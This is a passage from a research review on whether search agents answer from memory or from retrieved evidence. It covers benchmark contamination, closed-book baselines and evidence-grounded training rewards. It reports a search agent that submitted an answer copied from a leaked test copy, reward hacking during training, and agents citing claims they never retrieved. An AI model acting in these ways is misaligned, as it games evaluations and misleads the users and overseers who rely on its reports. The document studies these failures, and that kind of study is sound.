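They reported the results as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A classifier like this one produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a document counts as seen. A low threshold catches more of the seen documents but also raises more false alarms. The curve plots the share of seen documents caught against the share of unseen documents wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under it has a simple meaning:

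AUC = P(a random seen document scores higher than a random unseen one)

An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At 0.95, the classifier ranks the seen document above the unseen one in 95 of every 100 pairs. The share of flagged documents that the model has seen can be higher or lower than 95%, because it also depends on the threshold and on how common seen documents are.

Across nine Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, the AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. Three standard methods measure how predictable the document's text is to the model, and the best of them reached only 0.55 to 0.60.

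Part of this gap arises because the standard methods use only word probabilities, while the two-run comparison uses the model's activations. When Yu and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations for the document alone, with no second run, its AUC averaged 0.76. The two-run comparison averaged 0.84 but did worse than the simpler classifier on both Llama models. Most of the improvement over the standard methods therefore came from using activations rather than from adding a second run.

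A variant of the method reached 0.97 to 0.98 on three models. However, it chose v using the labels of 100 documents that were also among the 250 evaluation documents, which can inflate the score.

### Did the comparison detect exposure or age?

The main results used WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia passages built for detecting training data. Its "seen" passages are older than its "unseen" ones. Yu and colleagues give the dividing dates as March 2017 and February 2018. A classifier could therefore succeed by telling old text from new, without detecting anything about the model's training.

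Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how easily "seen" passages can be identified without using a language model. On WikiMIA, a classifier that only counted words caught 94.7% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. Checking only for dates in the text caught 52.3%, more than the best published method that used a model.

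Yu and colleagues confirmed their result on BookMIA, a dataset of book extracts, with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.97. But the "unseen" books in BookMIA all came out in 2023 or later, and the word-counting classifier reached 0.91. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, found similar problems in six datasets that researchers had assembled after the models' release.

WikiMIA's labels are also doubtful for these models. Das and colleagues point out that the set suits models trained between the end of its "seen" period and the start of its "unseen" period, which they give as 2023. All nine models that Yu and colleagues tested came out in 2024, so their training data may well include many of the "unseen" passages. If a model had seen both groups of passages, a difference between them could hardly reflect exposure.

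The AUC fell to chance when Yu and colleagues shuffled the labels, and it changed little when they varied the prompt or matched the passages by topic. These controls make it unlikely that the result is a statistical accident or an effect of subject matter. They don't rule out an effect of the articles' age, because two articles on the same topic from different years can still differ in the dates and events they mention.

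The signal disappeared on a third set, MIMIR, where the AUC was between 0.49 and 0.55. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in MIMIR, saying that its seen and unseen documents come from different collections. But Duan, Suri and colleagues, who built MIMIR, report in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) that they sampled both groups from the same sources, using the training and test portions of a public collection called the Pile. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) likewise describes the documents as shuffled before the split. If the groups had come from different collections, a classifier should also have found them easier to separate.

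It seems more likely that the signal vanished because the two groups no longer differed in age. This isn't conclusive, because MIMIR's labels are only reliable for models trained on the Pile, such as the Pythia family. The models Yu and colleagues tested may have trained on both portions, in which case even a perfect detector of exposure would have scored 0.5. Their experiments therefore don't rule out the method, but they provide no clean evidence that it detects exposure.

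Some open models allow a fairer test. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used copies of models that their developers had saved partway through training. Text used in training before that point counts as seen, and text used after it counts as unseen. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the two groups don't differ in age or topic, and word-based classifiers scored about 0.5. Six published detection methods also scored about 0.5 on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Those methods don't compare activations with and without a document in the context, so their failure is little evidence against the approach of Yu and colleagues, who could run theirs on the same data.

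*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) gives reason to expect a result lower than 0.95. It tested one of the strongest known methods, which requires training many comparison models, and the AUC still stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

### From exposure to source

Even a perfect detector of whether a document was in the training data wouldn't reveal where an answer came from. A model can read the answer from a document it was trained on, and it can also answer from memory when the document is new. If a newspaper published a profile of a chief executive this morning, the profile can't have been in the training data, but the model may know from hundreds of older articles that she runs the company. The detector would correctly classify the profile as new even if the model answered from memory.

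Yu and colleagues caution that a model with no detectable difference isn't necessarily safe, because it might use memory in ways that leave no such sign.

They also added random noise to the activations in groups of layers to test whether the layers they had identified were causally important. In one Qwen model, noise in layers 4 to 8 reduced the classifier's AUC from 0.95 to 0.54, so the classifier depends on information that passes through those layers. This doesn't show that the model used that information to choose its answer, and noise in the earliest layers had a similarly drastic effect in all three models they tested. Even if an intervention does change the answer, the altered activations might contain the answer itself or only guide later layers towards it, as *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) points out.

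### What a validated detector would need

To build a detector for individual answers, researchers would first need test cases in which memory and the page agree but the source of the answer is known. Natural examples don't come with that label, but researchers could create labelled ones by training two copies of an open model that differ only in whether they learned a set of invented facts, as Pham and colleagues did with contradictory facts. Both copies would then answer questions about these facts, given a page that states them. The copy that never learned a fact must get it from the page. In the other copy, researchers could block attention to the page and, separately, disrupt the memorised fact, and measure how much each change lowers the answer's probability.

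Sometimes the model's memory and the retrieved evidence are each enough to produce the answer, so changing only one would leave it intact. In other cases, both may have raised the answer's score. A detector should therefore estimate how much each source contributed, rather than attribute every answer to just one.

The detector would also have to beat a classifier that uses only the text, and stay accurate on decoy passages that contain the answer's words. It would need testing on real agent sessions that involve many pages, long reasoning and answers longer than a name. Brink and colleagues report that their probe works poorly when an answer has no clear name to examine. If the developers claim that a signal explains the model's choice, they should show that changing the signal changes which source the model follows.

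Finally, how accurate a detector needs to be depends on how often answers come from memory. Suppose 5% of answers do, and a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds of answer. Out of 1,000 answers, it would flag about 48 of the 50 that came from memory and about 48 of the 950 that came from a page, so half of its warnings would be wrong. That might be acceptable if a warning only triggers a second check, but not if it blocks the answer.

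Computation is not the main obstacle. Brink and colleagues' probe reads activations that the model computes anyway. Yu and colleagues' method requires a second run without the document, but their prototype took about a quarter of a second on average.

Access is a bigger problem, because both methods need the model's activations. Anyone can get these from a model with downloadable weights, but customers who use a closed model through its developer's service can't. Testing for exposure also requires the training data, and the developers of Llama and Qwen have released only the weights. Each model also needs its own probe, which may stop working when the developer updates the model.

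For the leading closed models, only the developer, or an auditor with the developer's cooperation, could build and check such a detector. The developer could attach the detector's score to each answer. Outsiders would have to trust a score they couldn't reproduce, though they could partly test it by changing the retrieved pages. If the detector attributes answers to the page but those answers rarely change when the page does, the detector is probably wrong.

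## How does memorised knowledge distort tests of search ability?

Few people who choose a search agent can inspect its activations or rerun it with altered pages, so they usually compare scores on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. A search benchmark should measure how well an agent finds information, but an agent can also score well by remembering it, and the score alone doesn't show how many answers were found and how many were remembered.

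A score can overstate search ability for three reasons. The test questions and answers may have been in the model's training data. Even if they weren't, the training data may have included enough general knowledge to answer the questions. Or the agent may find a copy of the test online while taking it.

To answer one benchmark question, a model must name the father of the footballer Kane Cornes. It might have learned the answer in training, either from the benchmark's own file or from newspaper articles about the Cornes family. An agent trained on neither might search for the question, find the file on a website and copy the answer.

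Developers look for the first problem with text-overlap checks. A program splits each test question into short runs of words and looks for the same runs in the training data:

overlap = runs that also appear in the training data / all runs in the question

A newspaper article about the family may give the answer but share no long run of words with the question, so the overlap can be zero. *LiveBrowseComp* makes the same point about broad knowledge. Another check is to search the training data for passages that state the answer. *CMASS* (2026), which presents a large set of search tasks, describes how NanoKnow did this for Natural Questions. But this check requires access to the training data, and the facts behind a question with many clues may be spread over many documents. Neither check can catch an answer found online during the test, because the model sees that text only when it searches.

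### How much models can answer without searching

The simplest way to measure the second problem is to remove the search tools. *LiveBrowseComp* did this with six models on four benchmarks, counting a question as correct if a model got it right at least once in four attempts. The 24 closed-book scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%. MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% on BrowseComp, whose questions are meant to require long browsing. Kimi-K2.6 got the highest score, on BrowseComp-ZH, a similar test in Chinese.

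These scores reflect more than memory. Two of the benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and GAIA, also test reasoning, so a model can work out some answers it never learned. For three of the models, search tools added only 5.8 to 9.0 points on HLE, which suggests that the exam mostly tests something other than search. The models also had four attempts and instructions to guess when unsure, so their accuracy on a single attempt may be much lower.

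Models can also answer many questions in older, easier test sets without searching. In *Think Big, Search Small*, DeepSeek scored 36.65% without retrieval, close to the 37.24% that DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored on the same 3,869 questions as a single agent with search. (The paper labels the first model only "DeepSeek", so the versions may differ.) Search raised Qwen3-32B's score much more, from 18.58% to 31.38%.

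The researchers had already tried to remove questions that didn't need a search. They dropped 256 of the original 4,125, including 182 from PopQA, because their agent had answered them without searching. DeepSeek could still answer about 1,400 of the remaining questions from memory. Agents often search for things they already know, so a search in the log is poor evidence that the agent needed one.

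*Think Big, Search Small* attributes DeepSeek's score to overlap between its training data and the benchmarks. Broad knowledge could explain the score equally well, since the questions are mostly about facts in Wikipedia. To address the problem, the researchers had Qwen3-32B write every final answer using only the reports the searching agents sent back. This keeps DeepSeek's memory out of the last step, though remembered facts could still enter through the queries or the reports.

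### Answers found online during the test

Han, Mankikar and colleagues at the company Scale AI studied the third problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025). They ran three of Perplexity's search agents on HLE, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions), then checked whether the agents had retrieved copies of these tests from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets.

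The agents retrieved such copies for about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1.0–1.2% of SimpleQA questions and 1.9–4.2% of GPQA questions. In one run, Sonar Deep Research compared its own answer with the one in an unofficial copy of HLE and submitted the copy's answer.

Questions for which an agent finds a copy may also be easier, so Han and colleagues reran the affected questions with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the copies added only about half a point to a whole HLE score (0.034 × 15). But small differences can matter on a leaderboard, and the researchers note that OpenAI's o3 led o4-mini on HLE by only 2.2 points.

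The true rate could be higher, because the check covered only web addresses and missed any copy in a blog post or a research paper. It could also be lower, because for HLE the check flagged every Hugging Face address that contained the letters "hle", which would include a dataset about athletes. The rate also varies between agents. Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's agents almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page in mid-2025, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

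Another test limited the agents to pages published before each benchmark's release. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with ordinary search, so later pages had helped. Some of those pages may have been copies or discussions of the questions, but others may have been ordinary new articles. Perplexity's date filter also depends on information that some pages lack.

The usual protections did not prevent the leaks. Benchmark developers often put a canary string, a unique piece of text, into a dataset so that others can recognise it and leave it out of training. They may also require people to request access. Han and colleagues found that users had posted open copies of restricted datasets, and that some had cut out the canary string. They recommend using several filters, checking retrieved text for the exact test questions and publishing the results of these checks. Publishing full search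 logs helps others audit a test, but it can also spread the questions further. (They published their own logs anyway.)

Unlike an agent that answers from memory, an agent that copies an answer key relies on the page it retrieved, and its answer would probably change if a tester edited the key. It found the answer by searching, but the search was much easier than the benchmark's designers intended. Showing that an answer depends on retrieved evidence is therefore not enough to show search ability.

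In August 2025, Han and colleagues concluded that developers should test search agents on benchmarks designed for finding information, such as BrowseComp. The closed-book scores on BrowseComp came out nine months later.

### Subtracting the closed-book score

If a model can answer some questions without tools, an obvious correction is to subtract its score without tools from its score with them. MiniMax M2.5 gained 28.5 points on BrowseComp, from 44.5% without tools to 73.0% with them, again counting a question as correct if any of four attempts was right. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 49.4 points, from 20.4% to 69.8%.

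The difference is only a lower limit on how many questions the tools made answerable. Let C be the closed-book percentage and S the percentage with search. The share of questions that a model answers with tools but not without them lies between

S − C and the smaller of S and 100 − C

MiniMax answered between 28.5% and 55.5% of all questions correctly only when it could search. The lower figure assumes that it kept every correct answer it could give from memory. If searching made it lose some of those, as happened when researchers removed the supporting documents from BrowseComp-Plus, the true share is higher. A tester can get an exact count by comparing the runs with and without search question by question.

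Subtraction also penalises models that know a lot, because they have less room to improve. MiniMax could gain at most 55.5 points, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro could gain 79.6. In *Think Big, Search Small*, search appeared to add less than one point to DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score and nearly 13 to Qwen3-32B's, but DeepSeek wasn't the worse searcher. In another test, each model split questions into smaller ones, and the same small agent looked these up and the same model wrote the answers in both cases. Accuracy was 39.18% when DeepSeek-V4-Flash split the questions and 33.94% when Qwen3-32B did.

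A tester could instead score each model only on the questions it can't answer without searching. Each model would then face a different test, and the models with the most memorised knowledge would be left with only the more obscure questions. Dropping every question that at least one model can answer without searching would give all the models the same test, but that test shrinks with every model added.

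### Questions about recent and obscure facts

LiveBrowseComp introduces a benchmark of the same name that uses facts models are unlikely to have learned. Each of its 335 questions depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before its construction.

The researchers started with six sources that continually add entries on world news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes. They discarded events that were widely covered or that people could have known about earlier, along with answers that might soon change, such as box-office totals. One entry they kept was an eight-minute documentary, *Where do I go from Here?*, released in March 2026. The question about it asks for the title, given the two production companies, the theme and the fact that the director also played the lead.

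People then wrote and checked the questions:

- Writers first had to solve at least two of ten BrowseComp questions, spending at least two hours on a question before giving up.
- The answer to a new question could not appear in the first three pages of results for its text.
- Three people checked the evidence for each answer and looked for other answers that also fitted.
- Three people tried to solve the question, and the researchers removed it if anyone succeeded within 30 minutes.
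- Three people looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and the researchers removed the question if older pages were enough.

Without tools, every model scored below 2%. The next table compares scores with search, now averaged over four attempts, on the old and new tests.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | −28.9 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | −35.8 |
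| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | −27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | −27.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | −23.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | −13.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | −34.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | −30.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | −30.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | −30.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | −32.4 |

The new questions might simply be harder. To test this, the researchers had another group of people attempt both sets using only web search. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions, and took about the same time on each set. This is good evidence that the two tests are similarly hard for people, but weaker evidence that they are similarly hard for agents, because a search index may cover obscure new pages poorly and a person can use some interactive databases that an agent's page reader can't.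 All the agents used the same search service, which the study lists as a limitation.

The agents also finished many BrowseComp questions after very few searches, as one would expect if they already suspected the answer. This pattern largely disappeared on LiveBrowseComp.

*LiveBrowseComp* also argues that rankings on older benchmarks no longer predict performance, because some models relied on memory more than others. GLM 5.1, the best open model on BrowseComp, fell behind both DeepSeek models on LiveBrowseComp. The study reports a rank correlation of 0.74 between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp (1 means an identical order), compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH.

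Much of this change comes from one model, DeepSeek v3.2. The scores in the table give a correlation of 0.77, slightly above the reported figure, and 0.92 without that model. The size of each model's drop is also only loosely related to its closed-book score. MiniMax M2.5 could answer nearly twice as many of the old questions from memory as GLM 5.1, but its score fell slightly less. Memory probably explains a good part of the general drop, but the evidence that it explains the differences between models is weak.

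No scores for newer models seem to have appeared. On the older BrowseComp, the highest score in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), a survey from August, was Kimi K3's 91.2%. That is well above every BrowseComp score in the table, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better searching. The software around the model may also differ, and *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-focused models, warns that this keeps BrowseComp scores from being strictly comparable.

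Models trained on later data may have learned the evidence for these questions. The recent evidence for the documentary question, for example, dates from February and March 2026. Anyone who uses the published set with a newer model should therefore measure that model's closed-book score instead of assuming it is still below 2%.

### Invented worlds

A test can invent its facts instead of relying on ones too recent to be in the training data. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents Mind-ParaWorld, which makes up future events about real people, clubs and companies. One question covers transfers of under-21 players between Manchester United and Borussia Dortmund over two seasons and asks which club gave its new signings more playing time. In the invented world, Ethan Graham played 1,830 minutes for Dortmund and Milos Petrovic played 540 for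 Manchester United, so the answer is Dortmund.

No web page contains these facts, so another language model acts as the search engine. It has the list of facts for each question and writes four short news items for every query. If a query is for a single fact on the list, one of the items includes it, but a query for several things at once returns only vague commentary.

The benchmark has 1,608 questions. When Chen and colleagues gave eight models all the facts and turned off search, the models answered 67–91% of the questions correctly. Seven of these models scored 6–39% when they had to search for the facts. Qwen3-32B fell from 91.0% to 18.4%, and it retrieved only 12.3% of the facts on average. GPT-5, which was tested only with search, scored 33.2%. The best model, MindWatcher 32B, appears to come from the same team as the benchmark.

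These scores measure search more directly than BrowseComp does, but they depend on an unusual search engine. It doesn't return the facts for a query about two players, whereas a real engine may return a useful page. Advice on writing queries raised Qwen3-32B's score to 27.2%, so part of the original difficulty was working out how the engine worked.

A model can still guess correctly when the facts are invented. The transfer question has two obvious candidates, so a model could guess correctly half the time. In one version of the test, a small model called Youtu Agent 7B ran about one search for every 50 questions and still answered 5.5% correctly. None of the three test conditions measured closed-book accuracy, which would have shown how much guessing could raise the scores of stronger models.

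Tests set in an invented future can also become outdated. The transfer question covers the 2026–27 football season, which is now under way. A model trained on real results from that season may remember facts that contradict the scenario, and the question then tests how it handles a knowledge conflict as well as how it searches. Models could also be trained on the published scenarios.

### Masked pages

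*Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents WebDetective, which uses real facts but controls how an agent can reach them. Its 200 questions come with an edited copy of Wikipedia that omits the direct route to each answer. To identify Kane Cornes's father, for example, the agent has to find his brother Chad, then Chad's stepmother Nicole, and then Nicole's husband Graham. The edited copy hides each name until the agent has opened the previous page in the chain.

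Song and colleagues kept only questions that one large Qwen model couldn't answer from memory, could answer when given the whole chain, and couldn't answer if any link was missing. People then checked the questions that passed.

The benchmark accounts for memory rather than trying to eliminate it. If an agent hasn't visited a page in the chain, the researchers separately ask the model for the missing fact. They count the agent as having had sufficient knowledge if the pages it visited and the facts it can recall cover the whole chain, or if the pages it visited support the answer by another route. They then score separately how well it used that knowledge and whether it declined to answer when it had too little.

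Of the 25 models tested, OpenAI's o3-Pro did best, with 56.0% correct. GPT-5 had two weaknesses that a single accuracy score would have hidden. It had sufficient knowledge on 79.0% of the questions but answered only 50.5% correctly, and it rarely declined to answer when its knowledge was insufficient. It scored 8.9 out of 100 on a measure that combines how often a model declines in such cases with how often its refusals are justified.

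Masking a page does not remove the fact from the model's weights. By this measure, GPT-OSS-120B had sufficient knowledge on only 16.0% of the questions, but it answered 24.0% correctly. At least 16 of its 48 correct answers therefore lacked a complete chain of pages and recalled facts. The model may have guessed these answers, or known them without knowing the links, as someone might know who Kane Cornes's father is without having heard of Nicole. The initial filter would not have prevented this, because it tested a different model.

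### Fixed document collections

BrowseComp-Plus takes its questions from BrowseComp but gives every agent the same fixed collection of documents. According to *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, an average of 6.1 of these documents are relevant to each question, and 2.9 contain enough to derive the answer. Similarly, a benchmark described by the research group Epoch AI uses a system called RetroSearch to give agents archived copies of web pages, so that models tested months apart see the same material.

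A fixed collection rules out several causes of a changed score, such as a new search ranking or a missing page. It also keeps out copies of the test, unless the collection already contains one. But it doesn't stop models from answering from memory, because the questions are the same ones they can partly answer without searching.

Its main advantage for studying memory is that researchers can control what the agent finds. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, placing the decisive passage in a model's context raised accuracy by 51.0 percentage points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron, compared with a neutral control. Testers can't measure this effect by running the original BrowseComp on the live web, because they don't control which pages the agent receives.

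Local collections are also much cheaper and faster to search. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues report that the searches for training an agent cost $4,548 on the live web and $17.52 on a local collection, and that the waiting time per run fell from 186 seconds to 0.8. Those figures are for training, but a local collection would also save money and time in a test that runs thousands of searches.

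Testers can combine these methods, since each has a different cost and lifetime:

| Method | Main cost | What makes it expire |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the closed-book score | Extra runs without tools | Nothing directly, but less remains to measure as models learn more |
| Recent, obscure facts | Skilled writers and several checkers for every question | Training data that includes the period, possibly within months |
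| Invented worlds | A large model to answer every search | Training on the published scenarios, or on what really happened |
| Masked pages | Finding, masking and checking a chain for each question | Models that learn the answer directly, which some may already have done |
| Fixed collections | Gathering and labelling the documents | The documents stay the same, but models gradually learn the answers |

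### What a high score shows

A high score on BrowseComp shows that an agent with search tools can answer many questions correctly. That may be all a customer needs to know about questions like those in the test, but the score doesn't show how many of the answers the agent found in web pages. MiniMax M2.5 averaged 60.4% with search. Given its closed-book result, anywhere from 15.9 to 55.5 of those percentage points could have come from questions it needed the tools to answer.

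The same calculation gives a much clearer result for LiveBrowseComp. GPT-5.4 scored 43.2% with search and under 2% without it, so it needed the tools for at least 41 of those points. This is strong evidence that its visible searches contributed to the answers. Memory may still have helped, because many of the clues concern older facts. In one question, the recent clue is a software flaw disclosed in 2026, but the answer is 2020, the year of a similar flaw in another program. A model that remembered the older flaw would have had a better idea of what to search for.

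A high LiveBrowseComp score also doesn't show how an agent behaves when it doesn't need to search. The benchmark's design makes memory useless, and an agent that searches well under those conditions may still answer familiar questions from memory while producing a search log that looks just as thorough.

The benchmark also leaves out the cases where reliance on memory does the most harm, which are those where the model remembers an answer that has since changed. A model may, for example, have a firm but outdated belief about who runs a famous company. The benchmark's filters remove famous events and answers that may change, so its questions rarely conflict with what the model remembers. They are closer to asking about an obscure documentary released last month, about which the model has no outdated belief. To test whether agents give up outdated beliefs, a benchmark would need to ask about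 well-known facts that had recently changed and count how often agents gave the old answer after retrieving a page with the new one.

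## Can training make answers depend on evidence, and should it always?

If an agent keeps giving an outdated name after reading a page with the new one, its developer might try to fix the problem with more training. But the usual training for search agents, outcome-only reinforcement learning, does little to prevent it, because the reward doesn't depend on how the agent reached its answer. The model attempts each question several times, a program compares its final answers with the correct one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

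Suppose a training question asks who runs a company, and the answer is A. An agent that finds A on a page earns a reward of 1. So does an agent that remembers A, runs a search it doesn't need and cites a page it hasn't used. Many developers use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which judges each attempt against the others at the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

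Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If all eight attempts in a group are correct, each has an advantage of zero, so training does not favor the ones that relied on a page.

The same formula limits how well reinforcement learning can overcome a strong memory. If the page correctly names B but the model follows it in only 1% of attempts, about 92% of groups of eight attempts (0.99⁸) will contain none that follow the page. Every reward in those groups is zero, so the model learns nothing from them. If the model follows the page 10% of the time, the figure falls to 43%. Training therefore works best on questions that the model already gets right sometimes. In *CTRL-RAG*, Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) drew 90% of their reinforcement learning questions from those that their model had answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts.

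### More correct answers, fewer supported claims

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) measured a side effect of outcome-only training on a medical search agent. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, searches clinical guidelines, a database of drugs and diseases, and research abstracts. It then writes a short, cited summary of the evidence and answers an exam question. The researchers first trained it to imitate 38,000 worked examples, keeping only those with correct answers and reasoning that the retrieved text mostly supported.

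Outcome-only reinforcement learning then raised the model's average accuracy on four test sets from 69.6% to 74.6%. But the share of claims in its summaries that had no citation, or cited a passage that didn't support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. A larger 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

One question concerned a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed diabetes and a past heart attack. The outcome-only agent looked up one guideline and correctly recommended metformin with a second drug, empagliflozin. It added that empagliflozin had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial, which it had never retrieved. The trial found a 14% reduction in those events and a 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths. A doctor who checked the guideline would find support for the treatment, and might then trust the wrong figure too.

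Chen and colleagues call all such claims fabricated, which is too strong for some of them, because a true statement made from memory without a citation also counts as unsupported. Neither of the unsupported claims in the diabetes example had a citation. The result shows that outcome-only training made the summaries less well supported, but not how much of the increase in unsupported claims came from misleading citations.

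When an agent isn't penalized for searching, it may also search for answers it already knows, so a search doesn't necessarily show that it needed evidence. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 searched for every question in seven test sets, including the 27.6% it could answer correctly from memory.

### Rewarding accuracy only when the citations hold up

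To correct this, Chen and colleagues made the reward for a right answer conditional on the evidence summary:

reward = accuracy × gate + 0.5 × support + 0.2 × relevance − 0.1 × search cost

A separate classifier estimates the probability that a cited passage supports each claim. If every claim has a citation that scores above 0.7, the gate is 1 and support is the average of the claims' scores. Otherwise, the gate is 0 and support is −0.5. The last two terms favour searches that return relevant results and discourage the agent from searching too often.

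Without those two smaller terms, a correct answer with an average support score of 0.9 earns 1.45, while the same answer with one unsupported claim earns −0.25. With this reward, the share of unsupported claims fell to 4.7%, and accuracy was 75.1%, about the same as with outcome-only training. Training with the support term but no gate left 12.8% of claims unsupported. The gated agent also scored 64.5 out of 100 for safety in simulated patient consultations, compared with 51.3 for the outcome-only agent.

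An agent that cites better might still choose its answer from memory and then look for passages that support it. To check for this, Chen and colleagues changed the evidence on 800 questions. In one test, they replaced each agent's search results with results for other questions. In another, they replaced them with a notice that the search had found nothing relevant.

| Training | Normal results | Results for other questions | No results |
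|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 69.6% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Outcome-only reinforcement learning | 74.6% | 69.4% | 67.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with the citation gate | 75.1% | 58.5% | 54.6% |

The normal scores are identical to the averages over the full test sets, so they probably don't come from the same 800 questions as the other columns, and the exact size of each drop is uncertain. But within those other columns, the gated agent scored 11 to 13 points lower than the other reinforcement learning agent, so its correct answers evidently depended more on having good search results.

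This is the best evidence among the training studies discussed here that a reward can change how much a search agent's answers depend on evidence. It doesn't show that the gated agent would follow a page that contradicted its memory, because the replacement results weren't chosen to contradict it. Some of the drop may also reflect caution, because the agent's instructions told it to report insufficient evidence. If an answer named no option, another model matched it to the closest one, which may not be the option the agent would have guessed. Chen and colleagues caution that their method enforces support for claims but can't ensure that the evidence influenced the decision.

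Greater dependence on evidence is a disadvantage when a search fails. The gated agent can then answer little more than half of the questions, while the outcome-only agent can still answer about two-thirds.

### Rewarding the links between steps

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, reward the agent when the steps in its trace fit together. Their method, VERITAS, defines three links. A query should follow from the reasoning before it, the reasoning after a search should use the results, and the final answer should appear in the last piece of reasoning.

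Existing agents already did well on the link between reasoning and queries, so the researchers gave it no weight in training. The full reward was

reward = exact match + 0.05 × use of results + 0.02 × match between reasoning and answer

A 14-billion-parameter model judged whether the agent's reasoning used the results it retrieved. The model was trained on about 24,000 examples labelled by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and agreed with a human's labels on 91 of 100 test cases.

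The most accurate version of the agent was trained with only the rewards for exact match and for using results. Its average score for using results was 0.697, compared with 0.608 for Search-R1, and its accuracy was 44.7%, compared with 43.1%. However, the same model supplied the reward for using results and judged that score, so some of the gain may come from the agent learning to produce outputs that this model rates highly.

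Zhou and colleagues also found that the timing of the reward mattered. When they applied it from the start of training, the score for using results reached 0.766, but accuracy was only 43.3%. They describe this as a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward is meant to encourage. In the main version, they rewarded only correct answers during the first pass through the data, then phased in the other reward.

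One of their comparisons shows why a score for written reasoning is a poor measure of evidence dependence. A version of Search-R1 also rewarded for correct formatting scored only 0.363 for using results, and it often searched again without commenting on what it had read. Yet it was as accurate as ordinary Search-R1. It may well have used the pages without writing about them. Another agent could write a careful summary of a page and then answer from memory.

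Zhou and colleagues didn't alter the search results to see whether the answers changed. Their main results therefore show that a real search agent's trace became more coherent, but not that its answers depend more on that trace.

### Rewarding the difference a document makes

Tan and colleagues tie the reward to a counterfactual. Each of their training questions comes with a set of documents D, and labels show which ones support the answer. After the model writes a response y, they calculate how probable that response was with all the documents in the context. They then remove one supporting document d at a time and repeat the calculation. The largest drop is the document's contribution:

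E(y) = log P(y | question, D) − min over d of log P(y | question, D without d)

The reward, called the contrastive likelihood reward, is

R(y) = E(y) / √T if E(y) > τ, and 0 otherwise

where T is the length of the response in tokens and τ is a threshold that filters out small effects.

Suppose a response has a probability of 0.9 with a document and 0.01 without it. Then E is log(0.9/0.01), or about 4.5. If the model could answer from memory, so that the probability without the document was 0.8, E would be only about 0.12 and the response would get almost no reward.

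A response can depend heavily on a document and still be wrong. In the version that did best in most tests, the researchers rescaled the reward to between 0 and 1 and set it to 0 for wrong answers. They tested this combined reward on PRGB, a benchmark that puts placeholders in its documents so that models can't answer from memory. Across two Qwen3 models, each with reasoning on and off, it beat a reward for accuracy alone by 1.0 to 3.0 percentage points.

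On the other test sets, one model's accuracy after training was 83.8% with documents and 27.9% without. The gap grew by about 6 points during training while accuracy without documents hardly changed, so the model got better at using documents. This doesn't establish that it relied less on memory when memory and the documents agreed, and the tests didn't measure how often it answered from memory when a document contradicted it.

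The reward can also encourage a model to appear to rely on the evidence when it doesn't. It covers the whole response, and the parts that earned the most included document numbers and copied dates. A model that already knew an answer could therefore increase its reward by quoting more of the page. Similarly, when the researchers left out the correction for length, the model soon wrote long, repetitive responses that hit the maximum length. Dividing by √T prevented this.

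The method needs extra calculations for every response and documents with reliable labels. The models in these tests also received a fixed set of 10 or 30 documents instead of searching, so the results may not carry over to an agent that has to choose what to look for.

### Training on altered pages

A more direct approach is to train the model on questions it would get wrong if it answered from memory. Ju and colleagues built Faithfulness-QA to do this. In one item's passage, the Virgin Mary appears to Kiyomori at Lourdes in 1858. The correct training answer is "Kiyomori", although the real passage named Bernadette Soubirous.

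To make such items, a program finds the name, date or number in the passage that matches the answer, then replaces it throughout with another of the same type from a list of 76,953. This worked for 56.7% of the 174,640 original questions. In most of the failures, the program couldn't recognise the answer as a name, date or number. The dataset therefore offers a lot of practice in copying facts, but very little in following a page's explanation or argument.

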